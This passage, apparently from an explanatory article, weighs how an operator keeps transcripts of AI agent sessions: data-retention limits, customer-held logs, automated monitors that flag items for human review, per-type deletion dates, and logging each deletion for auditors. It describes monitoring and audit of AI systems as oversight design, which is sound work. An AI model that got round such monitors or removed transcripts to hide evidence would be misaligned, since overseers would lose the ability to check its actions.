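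But restricting access doesn't satisfy the limits on storage, because the shop still holds Maria's data. A court can also still demand it. The new OpenAI and Anthropic systems allow the logs to stay with the customer, but then the customer decides how long to keep them and whether to investigate, even when its own staff may be at fault.

A sensible operator would combine these methods. It could remove passwords during recording and encrypt each customer's data separately. Automated monitors could read everything, while people see only what the monitors flag. The operator could also set a different deletion date for each type of transcript. For example, full transcripts of coding work on its own software usually contain little customer data, so it can justify keeping them much longer than transcripts of complaints.

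The operator should also record each deletion, with the run number, the date and the reason, but without the deleted content. Otherwise an auditor who later finds that a transcript is missing won't be able to tell whether a customer asked for erasure or someone removed the evidence.
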